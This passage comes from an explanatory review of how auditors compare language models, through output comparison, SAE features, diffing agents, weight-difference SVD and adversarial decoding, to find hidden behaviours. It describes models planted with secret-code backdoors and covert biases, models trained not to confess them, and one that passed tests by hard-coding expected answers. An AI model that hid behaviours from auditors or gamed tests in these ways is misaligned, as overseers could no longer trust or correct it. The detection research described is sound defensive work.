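The other method, adapted from work by Jiang and colleagues, applies a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, rather than to the models under comparison. Llama processes each prompt and answer, and the SAE identifies which features are active in Llama as it does so. The researchers count how many of A's answers and how many of B's activate each feature, and select the features with the largest differences. Gemini relabels these features and turns them into 40 hypotheses. The study therefore compares two ways of analysing answers, and its results don't show whether language models can match a crosscoder or any other method that uses A's and B's own activations.

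### Scoring the hypotheses

Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each hypothesis and pair of answers, a language model judge decided whether one answer showed the behaviour more strongly, without knowing which model had written it. This gives two scores:

frequency = prompts on which the judge picks either model / all prompts

accuracy = prompts on which the judge picks the predicted model / prompts on which it picks either

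Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Earlier work used a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. An evaluator looking for rare, dangerous behaviour would much prefer the first.

Three other language models rated every hypothesis from 1 to 5 on how interesting it would be if true and how abstract it was. The researchers also counted how many hypotheses the judge accepted on the original 1,000 prompts.

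They compared three pairs of models. One was a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, and another was a Gemma model before and after training to assume that the user is a woman. The third pair consisted of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are not public. These are some of the hypotheses about Qwen and Gemini:

| Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
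|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen presents potentially harmful advice as a simple solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| The Gemini preview uses tables to organise information | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| The Gemini preview uses more vertical bars and hyphens to draw tables | SAE | 95.7% | 9.2% |

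Hypotheses from the SAE and the language model scored similarly overall on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract, with an average abstraction score of about 4 out of 5 compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE's, and the judge usually accepted more of them. Some of the differences between models were easy to confirm by counting. The fine-tuned Qwen averaged 68 tokens per answer, compared with 496 for the original, and tables appeared in 13.9% of the Gemini preview's answers, compared with 0.7% of the stable version's.

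Most of the findings were not very interesting, with average ratings between 1.8 and 2.7. Irrelevant differences are therefore a problem for output comparison as well as for crosscoders. Both methods were more than 87% accurate on the fine-tuned models, but accuracy on the two Gemini versions was only 63% for the language model and 72% for the SAE. The Gemini comparison is closer to what an evaluator would face with a new release.

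Kempf and colleagues also compared the models' next-token probabilities. They looked for places in an answer where the two models' predictions differed strongly even though each model was fairly confident, and had both models continue from there. The continuations differed mostly in formatting, such as whether a formula began with one dollar sign or two.

### A difference that the prompts did not elicit

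Neither method found that the fine-tuned Gemma assumes its user is a woman. The model does so when asked what to wear to a wedding, but few WildChat prompts could reveal this assumption. Kempf and colleagues identified 57 suitable prompts among the 1,000 and sampled 200 answers to each from both models. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

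The judge was unreliable here too. It labelled one piece of travel advice containing "especially for women" as assuming a female user and another with the same phrase as neutral. The researchers suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.

An agent that writes its own prompts might do better than a fixed set of prompts. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that questions two models for up to ten turns and samples up to five answers per prompt from each. The researchers told it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. They ran it 50 times on each pair, with a different starting prompt each time.

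The agent found several differences between versions of Gemini. For example, when asked for help with severe violence, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline to its refusal, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. The rate of false findings was low when the two models were identical. In another test, the researchers gave one copy of a model hidden instructions, such as to avoid the letter "e" whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent was better at finding the behaviour than at working out what triggered it. Having a second model to compare helped with subtler instructions, where the agent almost always did better than one that could question only the altered copy.

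This agent missed the gender assumption too. It reported other differences that seemed real, such as the fine-tuned model no longer mentioning that it was an AI when users asked about safety-critical matters. Google DeepMind blames the test model, which also differs from the original in ways that are more obvious than the intended difference. That is a fair criticism of the test, but a question about wedding clothes would have revealed the assumption, and the agent never found one. Real models may also have dangerous behaviours alongside many differences that are easier to notice.

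### Does a description predict what the models do?

A description of a difference between two models is useful if it helps someone predict their answers. *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) tested descriptions this way, though on small classifiers of tabular data rather than language models. The classifiers were logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The two models in each pair differed by at most 5 percentage points in accuracy but gave different answers on 15% to 30% of inputs.

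A language model was given a sample of inputs with two classifiers' answers and described how the classifiers differed. Another language model then received this description, some new inputs and one classifier's answers to them, and predicted the other classifier's answers. One test used decision trees that were trained on blood-donation data and disagreed on 20% to 25% of inputs. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the descriptions, the predictions were correct on 70% of the inputs where the trees disagreed and 83% of those where they agreed.

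This works out at about 80% overall, close to the 75% to 80% that someone with no description could get by copying the first tree's answers. But copying would be wrong on every input where the trees disagree. Flipping the first tree's answer on a random 70% of inputs, for example, would get 70% of the disagreements right but only 30% of the agreements. The descriptions therefore contain information about where the trees differ.

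Doda and colleagues then also gave the describing model each tree's decision rules. The two figures rose to 75% and 94%, or about 90% overall. For logistic regressions and neural networks, adding the learned weights typically raised accuracy by 3% to 5% or made no clear difference. This is one of the few direct tests of whether internals improve on outputs alone. The internals helped most when they were rules that a language model could read, which a neural network's weights are not. Features with accurate labels might be readable too, but the study did not test them.

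### Training a model to describe its own changes

Another approach is to train a model to answer questions about how fine-tuning changed it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). They first produce many fine-tuned versions M₁, …, Mₙ of one base model, each with a known change yᵢ. They then train an adapter A, a small set of extra weights that they can add to any of these versions, to minimise the average of

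−log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

Here q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and P is the probability that version i, with the adapter added, gives the correct answer yᵢ. The adapter is meant to make a new version answer correctly too.

For the main test, the researchers made 4,760 versions that each brought up one topic, such as American basketball, only if the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

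| Method, with Qwen3-4B | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 |
| Guessing the topic from 20 ordinary answers | 1.38 |
| DIT | 4.76 |

DIT did about as well as a method that was given the secret code and used it in 20 questions. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character absent from DIT's training. This is good evidence that access to weights can reveal a behaviour that ordinary prompts would miss, because an outside auditor would have to guess both the form of the code and its first three digits.

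However, the adapter learned a narrow skill. A second adapter, trained to recover the headline behind a set of news stories, averaged 4.22 on its own task but only 1.22 on hidden topics, no better than asking the model directly. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. So an auditor facing an unfamiliar kind of behaviour would need thousands of models that show it to train on. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters failed on all 100 test versions of each of the five models tried. The researchers suggest that a model can bring up a topic without being able to work backwards to what triggers it.

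DIT also does not quite compare two models, because its adapter runs on top of the fine-tuned model and has no access to the original. The researchers do not know whether the adapter responds mainly to the weights or to the activations they produce.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a shared test for many of these tools. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or praising only the work of Anthropic's researchers. Some versions learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

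An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each tool. A run succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write varied texts for the audited model to continue outside the chat format.

Tools that read or changed activations helped less. Five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on models trained on documents with the weaker of the two methods against confession, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made little difference on models trained on conversations, and with the stronger method they lowered the success rate by about 4 points. One of these tools, an SAE, helped in a few cases. On a model sceptical of AI regulation, it raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two prompting tools raised them to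 15.

The agent did not always follow up on good evidence. For example, one model wrote programs that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter the SAE's output heavily because it was too long and noisy for the agent to use. A better agent might learn more from the same features.

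These results count against the usefulness of internals for auditing, at least with current agents. But these tools all examine only the audited model. None subtracts the original Llama's activations or trains a crosscoder on both models, so the results do not show how well comparing internals would work.

### Comparing weights and comparing predictions

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, tests two methods on the 56 models that do use a comparison. One starts from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix, and splits it into a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

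W_tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to a single direction v in its input and writes a single direction u to its output, with strength σ. In SVD rank truncation, researchers keep only the largest part of every matrix and ask the resulting model about its habits. The idea is that the largest part might contain the hidden behaviour, while the smaller parts might contain the effects of training the model not to confess.

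*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post about the same method, gives some support for this. The sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength is roughly the number of parts that matter. For instance, strengths of 10, 4 and 2 give 120/100 = 1.2. In the AuditBench models, most of these values were between 1 and 2. When asked about its quirks, one complete model gave a bland answer about hedging. The truncated version answered that it might agree too readily with users who claimed certain professional affiliations, which is close to its actual bias in favour of Anthropic's researchers.

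The method identified the behaviour in 85% to 98% of attempts on models trained on documents, but in 18% to 38% on models trained on conversations. Before any training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and those trained on conversations 10.5%. Removing that training may therefore restore confessions, but it can't help a model describe a habit it could never describe. According to the post, nobody has confirmed what the separate parts represent. On another model with 52 hidden biases, keeping only the largest part revealed no biases, and keeping two or three parts revealed three biases.

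These success rates are not directly comparable with those in the original AuditBench study, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 to guess the behaviours. The post used GPT-5, a stronger model, which may explain some of the improvement.

The ICML paper's other method, adversarial decoding, compares the two models' scores for each possible next token and exaggerates the differences. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a revealing word a probability of 0.5% and the original gives it 0.01%. Ordinary sampling will rarely produce the word, but adversarial decoding favours it because the fine-tuned model makes it fifty times more likely. The method matched rank truncation without using the weights. It also worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the original as the reference. But it needs the scores for individual tokens, which the developer of a closed model may not provide.

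Other work also suggests that these scores are informative. The MATS research programme describes a method called Diff Mining, which extracts telling tokens from such differences. It identified the subject of fine-tuning significantly better than earlier model diffing methods, and it found more than a third of the biases planted in other models without prompts aimed at those biases.

### What each approach can miss

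Jiralerspong and Bricken argue in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that model diffing, unlike behavioural evaluation, doesn't require knowing what to look for. This is a good argument against relying on fixed tests, but a weaker one against the output methods above, because nobody had to specify tables or suicide helplines in advance. The remaining advantage of internal comparison is that it may reveal differences that never appear in the answers.

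Comparing activations, like comparing outputs, depends on the choice of inputs, although narrow fine-tuning often leaves traces in activations even on unrelated text. Comparing weights requires no inputs. *Watch the Weights* recommends it for finding hidden triggers, because activation-based methods often need data similar to the unknown training data. It reports that the largest parts of a weight difference correspond to newly acquired behaviours.

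Comparing models internally can also lead to a kind of causal test that comparing answers can't provide. An agent could learn which requests make Gemini mention a helpline by changing one word at a time, but not which component produces the response. Steering and ablation can help identify the component, but they need access to the model's activations, and most of the features a crosscoder finds will be irrelevant to the behaviour.

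Comparing outputs is a sensible first step for a developer deciding whether to release a new version, because it takes little work and directly shows differences in behaviour. Comparing internal representations is most useful afterwards, to explain a difference that matters, or at the same time if the developer has reason to suspect a hidden trigger.

The existing evidence can't settle how much comparing internal representations would add for ordinary models. The clearest results in its favour come from models with one planted change, and the output-based methods it was tested against usually had few prompts or no access to the trigger. None of these studies compares an agent using a crosscoder with the same agent using a good output-comparison tool, on the same pair of ordinarily trained models and with the same budget. Llama and Qwen would be a good pair for this test because crosscoders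 have already produced a list of differences between them, including political ones. An agent that saw only the two models' answers might find the political differences within a few prompts, or it might never ask about them.
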